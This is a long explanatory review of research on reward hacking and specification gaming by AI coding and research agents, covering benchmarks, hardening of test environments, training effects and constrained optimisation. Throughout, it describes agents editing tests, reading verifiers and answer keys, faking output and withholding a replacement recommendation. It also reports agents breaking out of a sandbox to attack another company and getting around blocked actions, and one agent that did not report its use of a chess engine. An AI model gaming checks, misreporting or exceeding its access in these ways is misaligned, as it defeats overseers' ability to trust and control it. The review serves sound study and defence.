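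Read-only tests would have prevented little of the cheating in a more recent experiment. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Agents cheated in 467 of 840 episodes but edited the test file in only 27 of them, so protecting that file would have blocked at most 6 percent of the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its episodes and never edited the file.

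Some models still edit tests, though. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that on ImpossibleBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 21 to 68 percent of sessions, depending on the condition, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 11 to 14 percent. How much read-only test files reduce gaming depends on which exploit a model tends to use.

Models also tended to cheat more when they had more attempts and more tools. Across all the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80 to 83 percent and cheating on the contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent. On LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more when they had tools for running code and editing files, sometimes even when the tools made their honest performance worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that training with tools has made models more inclined to cheat in settings that resemble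 that training. If so, the tools act partly as a cue, much as listing the sabotage action did in Kanchi's experiment.

### An extra option that reduced cheating

ImpossibleBench also contains a counterexample to the idea that less freedom is safer. In the main experiments, the agent was instructed to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, but it could not end the run, which lasted a fixed number of turns. After each failed submission, it received the list of failures and another turn.

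Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option, on finding an error in the task, to submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option caused a relatively small drop in honest performance on the original tasks.

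The option to ask for help left every way of cheating available, so by Skalse and colleagues' definition the tasks were as hackable as before. An agent that only maximised test passes would have ignored the option, since asking for help passes no tests. GPT-5 and o3 therefore can't have been pursuing test passes alone. Much of their cheating seems to have happened because, without the option, they had no acceptable way to fail.

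The option did come with an instruction about when to use it, and instructions alone can have large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the researchers compared four prompts. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent and o3's from above 85 percent to 33 percent, with no significant change in performance on the original tasks.

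But the prompt's wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where the researchers tested the stop option. GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of the contradictory tasks with a loose prompt and 54 percent with a strict one that told it to stop. Giving it a way to stop lowered the rate by another 45 percentage points.

Ozer and Nti found a similar effect without changing the agents' options. They originally told the agents that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then added a short passage explaining that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. With this passage, the agents did not cheat in any of the 280 episodes, 200 of which used models that had cheated before. The tasks were very simple, such as recognising palindromes, so the passage may be less effective in a large software project.

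It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond programming. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* lists its main limitations: it covers only Python code and one form of cheating, and it relies on a language model to alter the tests. The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tests against known correct solutions and removed the faulty tests, but they had no such solutions for LiveCodeBench.

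### Hardening tasks that agents can solve honestly

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied the more common situation in which an honest solution exists but a shortcut is easier. It tested 13 models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, all of which are now superseded.

The tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, investigating a fault through log files, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain in which later steps depend on earlier results. Thaman used logs of every command and file access to detect exploits, and scored gaming separately from correctness. A run could therefore count as both correct and an exploit, for example if the agent copied the right answers from a file meant for the scorer.

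The ordinary version of the environment imitates common practice in public benchmarks, with scoring scripts and related files in places the agent can reach. Thaman then tried four ways of hardening it, separately and together. They differ in how far they restrict the agent and how far they improve the scoring:

| Hardening | Runs with an exploit | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
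| Random names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | Scoring |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | Scoring |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | Access |
| Scorer outside the sandbox, strict output format, protected files | 3.8% | Both |
| All four | 0.8% | Both |

Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2 percent with no hardening to 82.8 percent with all four measures. This is a much better tradeoff than hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench, presumably because honest agents didn't need most of what Thaman removed, such as a file of precomputed answers.

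Reducing access on its own cut the rate by 2.4 points, and verifying each step on its own cut it by 2.1. No single measure reduced the rate nearly as much as all four together. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the total possible reduction of 6.5, so some exploits must have been preventable by more than one measure.

The comparison between access and scoring isn't quite fair. Removing a file automatically lowers the number of recorded exploits, because agents can't read it. A stricter scoring rule leaves the agent free to try the exploit, and Thaman counts attempts even when they earn nothing. The models also didn't learn from one run to the next, so a stricter rule could discourage an attempt only if the agent noticed the rule, perhaps by reading the instructions or a checking script. Scoring fixes might reduce gaming considerably more in training, where agents learn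 from what earns reward.

Some of the paper's percentages are also hard to reconcile with its sample sizes. Each task family has ten instances of six steps, so one exploit in 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7 percent, yet the paper lists 0.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3 in one family. The overall drop is large enough to take seriously, but the small differences between models or measures are not.

### More gaming with the same access

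Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

All 13 models gamed the hard versions more often than the standard ones. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had no recorded exploits on the standard versions, reached 1.8 and 1.2 percent. These two increases are too small to be significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant.

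An exploit becomes more attractive when honest work takes longer or is less likely to succeed. A low rate of gaming on easy tasks is weak evidence that an environment's restrictions are adequate for hard ones. (The experiment isn't perfectly clean, because the hard versions also contain more decoys, some of which may have given agents extra chances to go wrong.)

ImpossibleBench found the opposite effect of difficulty, with agents cheating more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The two results are compatible. In ImpossibleBench, an agent usually has to pass all the unaltered tests as well as the altered one, so it must solve most of the original problem for its cheat to work, and this is harder when the problem is harder. In Thaman's tasks, an agent can often skip the difficult work.

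Chain length also mattered. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off. If every step carried the same small risk, the rate would have climbed gradually instead.

Thaman's explanation is that agents can check their own work in the first four steps, for example by counting records or comparing formats. The fifth step is the first that the scorer judges on data the agent can't see. An agent that can't confirm its honest work will pass has more reason to look for a shortcut. The jump appears in all four families, which supports this account, but nobody has tested it by moving the hidden check to an earlier step. The sample is also small, with five chains of each length per model, so the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

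If the explanation is right, hiding the criteria can encourage gaming, although hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming in Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues counted only cheating that passed the tests, while Thaman counted attempts. Hidden criteria make an exploit less likely to work, but they also make honest work less certain to be rewarded.

### How many tasks have exploits?

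In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all since superseded, to pass each task without solving it as intended. The agents couldn't see the verifier, the tests and scripts that decide whether a solution passes.

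The agents gamed 323 tasks, or 16 percent. Some benchmarks share tasks, and 323 is about 17 percent of the 1,860 distinct ones. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presented an earlier version of the dataset and reported 331. Because the researchers asked the agents to cheat, these figures show how many tasks can be gamed, not how often agents game them unprompted. They are also a minimum, because other agents might find exploits that these three missed.

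Many tasks had several exploits. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. In different runs, the agent passed by faking the software packages, faking a running process, or replacing the tool that reports the resolutions, so blocking any one of these exploits would have left the other two.

Restricting access could prevent only some kinds of exploit. Of the 3,632 successful hacks in Terminal Wrench, 2,243 involved hollow solutions, which pass the tests but contain no real logic, and 1,071 involved made-up output. (A hack can belong to more than one category.) The tasks require agents to produce a program or some output, so no reasonable restriction would take that ability away, and only better tests can catch these hacks. Access restrictions look more useful against the 529 hacks that read the verifier or an answer key and the 428 that replaced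 system programs or libraries.

Terminal Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, has since improved. The researchers found exploits in 13 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Version 2.1 revised 28 tasks after community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

### Patching a task until attacks fail

Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated the repairs with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the task without solving it. A fixer then changes the verifier or the environment to block the exploit. A solver attempts the task honestly to check that an honest solution can still pass. If the solver fails, the system discards the patch. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

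Two additions help the loop find more exploits. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which a real agent wouldn't normally see, and fixers working on different tasks can share patches that apply to all of them. All the agents in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but on one benchmark a fixed reference solution replaced the solver.

The researchers tested the result with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It attacked the patched tasks once with descriptions of already published exploits and once without hints. It also attempted the tasks honestly. KernelBench tasks require code that runs quickly on graphics processors, while Terminal Bench covers a wide variety of command-line jobs.

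| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal Bench before | Terminal Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the patches also reduced unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61 percent to zero. Letting the hacker read the verifier and letting fixers share patches both mattered. Without either, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker could find no new exploits, and known exploits still worked 52 percent of the time.

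The zero success rates are limited evidence that the verifier would stop an agent in training. The KernelBench evaluation covers one task, and the attackers never saw a score, so the researchers could test the same submissions against every version of the verifier. An agent in training gets a reward after each attempt and can adapt over many thousands of attempts. No successes in 133 attacks with known exploits is also consistent with a true success rate of around 2 percent, which may be enough for training to find and reinforce an exploit.

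#### Patches that blocked honest work

The 98 percent figure for honest attempts on KernelBench does not reflect a serious failure in the loop's own final version of the verifier. Its patches blocked all the known exploits, but they also blocked every honest attempt.

The cause was that the reference solution standing in for the solver happened not to use the standard method for submitting custom code, so it still passed after the patches broke that method. The researchers had to show the fixer an honest solution that failed and ask it to relax the defences that blocked it. This restored honest performance to 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and all the attacks still failed.

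Two defences were responsible. One restricted the agent by disabling programming features that exploits used but legitimate code also needed. The other changed the scoring procedure by altering how the verifier ran each submission, which broke legitimate programs that set up their own connection to the graphics processor.

On Terminal Bench, where a real solver checked the fixes, the damage was smaller, but about one in seven honest attempts that would previously have passed now failed. In a task about repairing a statistical program, the fixer added tests that compared the program's calculations with a reference version. These tests caught agents that faked success but also rejected legitimate repairs that used a slightly different formula. The solver confirms only that at least one honest solution still passes, so the tests can still reject others.

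Patches can even create openings for exploits. When Zhong, Segal and colleagues ran the Terminal Bench loop with a hacker that couldn't see the verifier, the success rate of known exploits rose from 52 to 56 percent. After another model removed attacks that were really honest solutions, the increase was larger, from 43 to 51 percent. They think that the patches added scripts and checks that the known exploits could take over, and that the fixer had no reason to block those exploits because the hacker had never found them.

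### Why hardening worked better on KernelBench

All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same verifier, which checks that the submitted code gives the right output and measures how fast it runs. A patch for one task therefore protects the others, and the final verifier for the task in the evaluation contained defences from 13 other tasks. The true objective is also unusually easy to check, since correct output and speed are most of what people want from the code.

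Terminal Bench tasks share little beyond some setup code. One might involve repairing a program and another configuring a server, and each needs its own tests to check that the job is done. Sharing patches helps only with the common parts. Bercovich and colleagues point out that exploits specific to one task are harder to patch than exploits of shared scoring code.

Agents on Terminal Bench also have more freedom to interfere with the tests than agents on KernelBench. A KernelBench agent submits a file that the verifier loads, while a Terminal Bench agent works on a whole computer system, and by default the tests later run in that system with the same permissions. The agent can therefore alter the programs that the tests depend on. All eight known exploits in the Terminal Bench evaluation interfere with the test environment in this way. The patches reduced the success rate of each exploit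 but eliminated none, and the most successful still worked 73 percent of the time, down from 87 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. People devised all eight Terminal Bench exploits, and agents hadn't used them in practice, whereas agents had found many of the KernelBench exploits themselves. The loop's hacker is more likely to discover the kind of exploit that agents find. But the unhinted attacks, which don't depend on either collection, also fell much further on KernelBench, so the difference between the tasks is probably real.

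Running the tests on a separate, clean system would prevent some of this interference, but many jobs consist of changing the system itself, so the tests have to examine what the agent has left behind, which isn't always enough. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that its contents can't be recovered. Inside the agent's sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test run there can verify that the agent overwrote the file. Restricting the agent is also difficult, because the honest solution ends with deleting the file too.

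## With the same access, why do some agents game far more than others?

Agents with identical tools, files and permissions can game at very different rates. On Thaman's standard tasks, o3 used exploits fairly often, while Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits. Access can't explain this gap, so training is the obvious alternative. If training explains most gaming, restricting an agent's tools may address only the smaller part of the problem.

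### Before and after reasoning training

A good way to isolate training is to compare a model with a later version of itself. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this with four pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The later model in each pair had gone through reasoning training. This is reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and earns reward for good answers, including on mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. Both models in a pair then faced the same settings:

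| Setting | Behaviour counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a ratings link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
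| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns high reward |

In all four pairs, the later model's rate of gaming was higher than the earlier model's, by 32 to 170 percent. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, 32 percent, but this probably understates the effect because the earlier OLMo model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reasoning models. The next smallest increase was 56 percent, from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek R1.

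Gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in the three coding settings and 43 percent in the other five. Data entry counts as a coding setting because the agent works at a command line. The models had practised on coding problems during training, so they may have learned similar exploits there. They may also have picked up a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations.

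Some of the increase in coding probably comes from greater skill. The earlier models often had trouble making any progress in data entry, and an agent must be able to get through a task to game it. The 43 percent figure is likely a better guide to how much the models' inclination to game changed, since choosing a listed answer or leaving out a link takes little skill.

Gaming also needs very little latitude. An agent in the multiple-choice settings can do nothing except pick an answer, yet the version with the revealed score had one of the three highest gaming rates, averaged across the leading models that the researchers also tested. (Those models, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now old. Grok 4 gamed most and the two Claude models least.)

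Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect than reasoning training. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming, and two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at high effort. So longer reasoning alone can't explain the effect of training.

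Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two kinds of instruction. In the settings with an impossible task, they told the agent to skip it or to run a command that ended the attempt. This greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but other models gamed as much as before or slightly more. The option to stop in ImpossibleBench also worked best on OpenAI's models. The other instruction forbade the particular exploit. It reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had gamed little to begin with. It almost ended gaming in the sales setting, but the reductions were smaller in the two LiveCodeBench-style coding settings. A designer can only forbid exploits that somebody has thought of, so most real instructions would probably reduce gaming less than these did.

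### Training on a flawed reward

The companies that trained those eight models didn't publish every reward they used. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) avoided this problem by training models themselves in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds from 2017, into text for language models. Some of these worlds have an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures the true objective.

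In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps and rewards it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The agent can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden square, and the observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all of them scored near the minimum and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared after training. The agents had the same moves available before and after, so the gap came from training on the proxy. The table shows approximate results for the two largest models.

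| World and model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |

Training can improve an agent even when it leaves a gap of this kind. In Absent Supervisor, these models' hidden reward rose well above the floor, and the larger model beat the smaller one by 15 points on both measures. This resembles the earlier example of choosing among random options, where the chosen option got better even though the proxy overrated it.

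The Boat Race result is odder, because the exploit doesn't seem to have earned more observed reward than completing laps would have. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model, completed laps without any training in this world and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The trained models instead found the back-and-forth trick immediately, and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, a training method that credits individual steps, and a bonus for varied output, but none of these stopped the behavior.

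The same world complicates the finding about reasoning training. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the version of the large model without extended reasoning, had a hidden reward of −9, far below the reasoning version's 48. But its observed reward was also negative, at −20, so the model was incompetent at the task rather than gaming it. The prompt hadn't mentioned the goal, and when the researchers told the model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose to 22.

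An agent can also behave well by accident. In an environment that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an excellent hidden reward, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it. A test that recorded only the score would have counted this as safe behaviour.

### Comparing models on one test

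The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for several models that Gray Swan's front page doesn't list.

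| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, while all of Thaman's hardening measures together cut the exploit rate by a factor of eight. These ratios aren't comparable, because the first contrasts the best and worst of 20 models and the second is an average over 13 models on different tasks. The larger first ratio therefore doesn't establish that training is the more important influence.

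Gaming rates also vary within companies. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing finished models can't establish which difference between them is responsible. It could be the training tasks, the reward, later safety training, or simply the ability to do the work honestly.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which some people would call carelessness. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this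 makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It pays for its public evaluations itself and sells private ones to AI developers.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a low rate of gaming on one test would carry over to others. The researchers took simple text games, gave each agent a mock file system and planted exploits in it. Because they chose the exploits in advance, a program could detect each use without anyone's judgement. The table shows five of their 12 models, all from before the latest generation, and the share of runs in which each used an exploit.

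| Model | Reads hidden solution | Uses a bug in the game | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs less than any other model but tampered with its opponent's instructions far more. A single average hides this difference and how much a given restriction would help. If the four columns count equally and agents don't switch to another exploit, fixing the bugs would remove about 95 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gaming but only 10 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Preventing agents from opening or editing an opponent's instructions would remove almost none of Claude's gaming but most of Gemini's.

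These percentages come from small samples (28 percent for bugs is probably seven runs out of 25). The detector is also strict, since opening the hidden file counts as a hack even if the agent was only looking around. But large differences between settings appear elsewhere too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80 percent of its runs on one early set of programming tasks.

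### The same agent in different circumstances

A model's rate of gaming can change while its access stays the same, so gaming is not a fixed trait that training gives it. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and left the planted exploits as they were. Most models cheated more as the difficulty rose, as in Thaman's experiment. Telling agents to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models tested, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, though not to zero. Threats had little effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated somewhat less when the prompt said that their existence depended on winning.

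Memory also mattered. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often played several games before opening the file containing the answer, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a plainer explanation is that the agent now knew where the answer was. The runs with an early hack also include more of the models that were inclined to hack anyway, which would raise the repeat rate even if the first hack changed nothing.

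Seeing another agent's exploit can change behaviour even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used programming problems from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. Every agent had the same five tools and the same rule against bypassing tests or writing special cases for them. Some could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. In one experiment, Vaid varied only how many accepted cheats this record contained:

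| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheating with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Training therefore seems to determine both how often an agent games when left alone and how far its surroundings can sway it. The Claude result may not hold everywhere, though. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

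One example may have such a large effect because it teaches the agent a method that works, or because it suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96 to 68 percent, although the code shown was identical. In runs without any example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told in one sentence that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that, in nearly every case, a reviewer had rejected.

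An agent that seems inclined to cheat may sometimes be reading a vague instruction reasonably. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its ability to play chess against a very strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Although the engine was still available, Astra didn't use it in any of the next five games, and lost. Five games is a small sample, but a change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance. Misreading the instruction is a weaker excuse for Astra's failure to report that it had used the engine.

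### Stated limits and enforced limits

The rule in Vaid's experiments was a stated limit, an instruction that the agent can break. With an enforced limit, the surrounding system prevents the agent from breaking it, for example by blocking access to a file. Only enforced limits reduce action latitude, because a stated limit leaves every exploit available. A stated limit works only to the extent that the agent's training and circumstances lead it to comply.

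Google DeepMind saw cheating vary within a single group of research agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 100 agents received 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and were told not to cheat. One found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. Eventually 14 percent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the problem. Vaid notes that the agents that reported it had no tools to stop the spread. More freedom of action might have helped if it had let honest agents suspend the grader.

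Developers can also believe that they are enforcing a limit when they aren't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack.

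Much of this activity was specification gaming on a large scale. The agents were looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer, and METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. A score on a single test is a narrow objective, but pursuing it led the agents into another company's systems. Communication also gave them more freedom of action than any had alone. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others, and together they reached milestones that METR thinks no single agent could have reached. Anyone assessing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

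Other developers have had similar trouble. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a British evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The two companies' newer models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's benchmark. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer's good average on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about agents with far more freedom to act.

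Enforcement can also be too narrow, because an agent with a command line can often reach the same outcome without the blocked action. According to MIRI, when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Does training matter more than access?

The effect of the model and the effect of its access depend on each other, so there is no general answer. If an environment contained no exploit that an agent could reach, Gemini 3.8 Flash would game it no more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. With many exploits in reach, the difference between those two models could decide whether gaming is rare or common. An experiment could measure this interaction by giving models from before and after reasoning training the same tasks, with open and with restricted access, but none of these studies did so.

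Better training reduces how often an agent games its tasks, while an enforced limit on what the agent can do reduces the damage from each attempt, including attempts that nobody predicted. An agent that games 0.8 percent of its tasks will game about 80 out of 10,000. If it can only choose answers from a list, the result is 80 wrong answers. If it can delete shared files or reach other companies' systems, one of the 80 might be a serious incident. Even a very low rate may therefore be too high for an agent with wide access.

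Access also affects what an agent learns in training. An agent can earn reward by using an exploit available there, and the habit may persist after it moves to a different job. The large increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in coding settings fits this account but doesn't prove it. If the account is right, removing an exploit from a training environment could reduce gaming even where similar exploits remain available.

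## Can constraints in training prevent gaming?

Developers can rarely find every exploit in a training environment, so many try to remove the benefit of using exploits instead. They train the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping unwanted behaviour within a set limit.

The formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. To the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, it adds a second number, the *cost*, which the agent incurs when it does something the designer wants to limit. The task is to find the policy π that solves

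$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For a coding agent, the cost might be 1 in any episode in which it edits the tests and 0 otherwise. J_C is then the share of episodes with an edit, and d = 0.1 allows one in ten.

Osei credits Altman with formalising the framework in 1999. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep reinforcement learning with an algorithm that guarantees near-compliance with the constraints at every training update. Part of the motivation was that a reward plus a few constraints can be easier to write than a single reward that produces all the right behaviour.

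### Putting a price on cost

Most algorithms turn the limit into a price. They combine reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,[J_C(\pi) - d]$$

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and it can't be negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\right)$$

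Here η is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

Suppose that editing the tests earns the coding agent 10 per episode and honest work earns 6, with d = 0.1 and η = 2. The penalty per unit of cost starts at 0, so the agent edits the tests every time. In the first round, its cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the penalty rises by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Gaming now nets 8.2, which still beats 6. After two more rounds the penalty is 5.4, gaming nets only 4.6, and the agent switches to honest work. The designer didn't need to know in advance that gaming earned 4 more than honest work, because the penalty kept rising while the agent exceeded the limit.

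But the price doesn't stay at 5.4. With no violations, it falls by 0.2 per round until it drops below 4, at which point the agent games for one round and the price jumps again. Over a full cycle the agent games in one round out of ten, which is exactly what the limit allows. (Real training changes a policy gradually, so the swings would be less abrupt.)

A maximising agent therefore has a reason to commit violations up to the limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, observed this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery down. They set a limit of 1 percent for each type of violation. Their preferred method adjusted the penalties so that violation rates rose towards the limit.

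### Penalties, averages, caps and masks

With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses λ once. In the coding example, a penalty of 3 changes nothing and a penalty of 5 ends the gaming, so the designer has to know roughly how much the exploit is worth.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly in search of higher scores. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that it may produce programs that score higher by ignoring a constraint and accepting the penalty. The guidance recommends increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, adding to the problem description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid regardless of score. It also recommends scanning each program for forbidden operations and returning no score if the scan finds any. Unlike a penalty, a withheld score can't be offset by better performance elsewhere.

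With a limit on average cost, training can set the penalty weight automatically, but the limit ignores how the cost is distributed across episodes. If 99 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, and the agent meets a limit of 1. In that one episode, the agent could have deleted a company's records. Limits on expected cost are common in practice, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes them as representative of constrained safety training for language models.

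Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, tested whether limits on individual examples work better than a limit on the average. They fine-tuned small language models on example answers, without reinforcement learning. In the safety task, a model had to stay close to a helpful model on ordinary requests while giving refusals a minimum probability on unsafe ones. The average limit used one multiplier for all the training examples. The per-example limit gave each example its own multiplier, which could keep rising until the model met the limit on that example.

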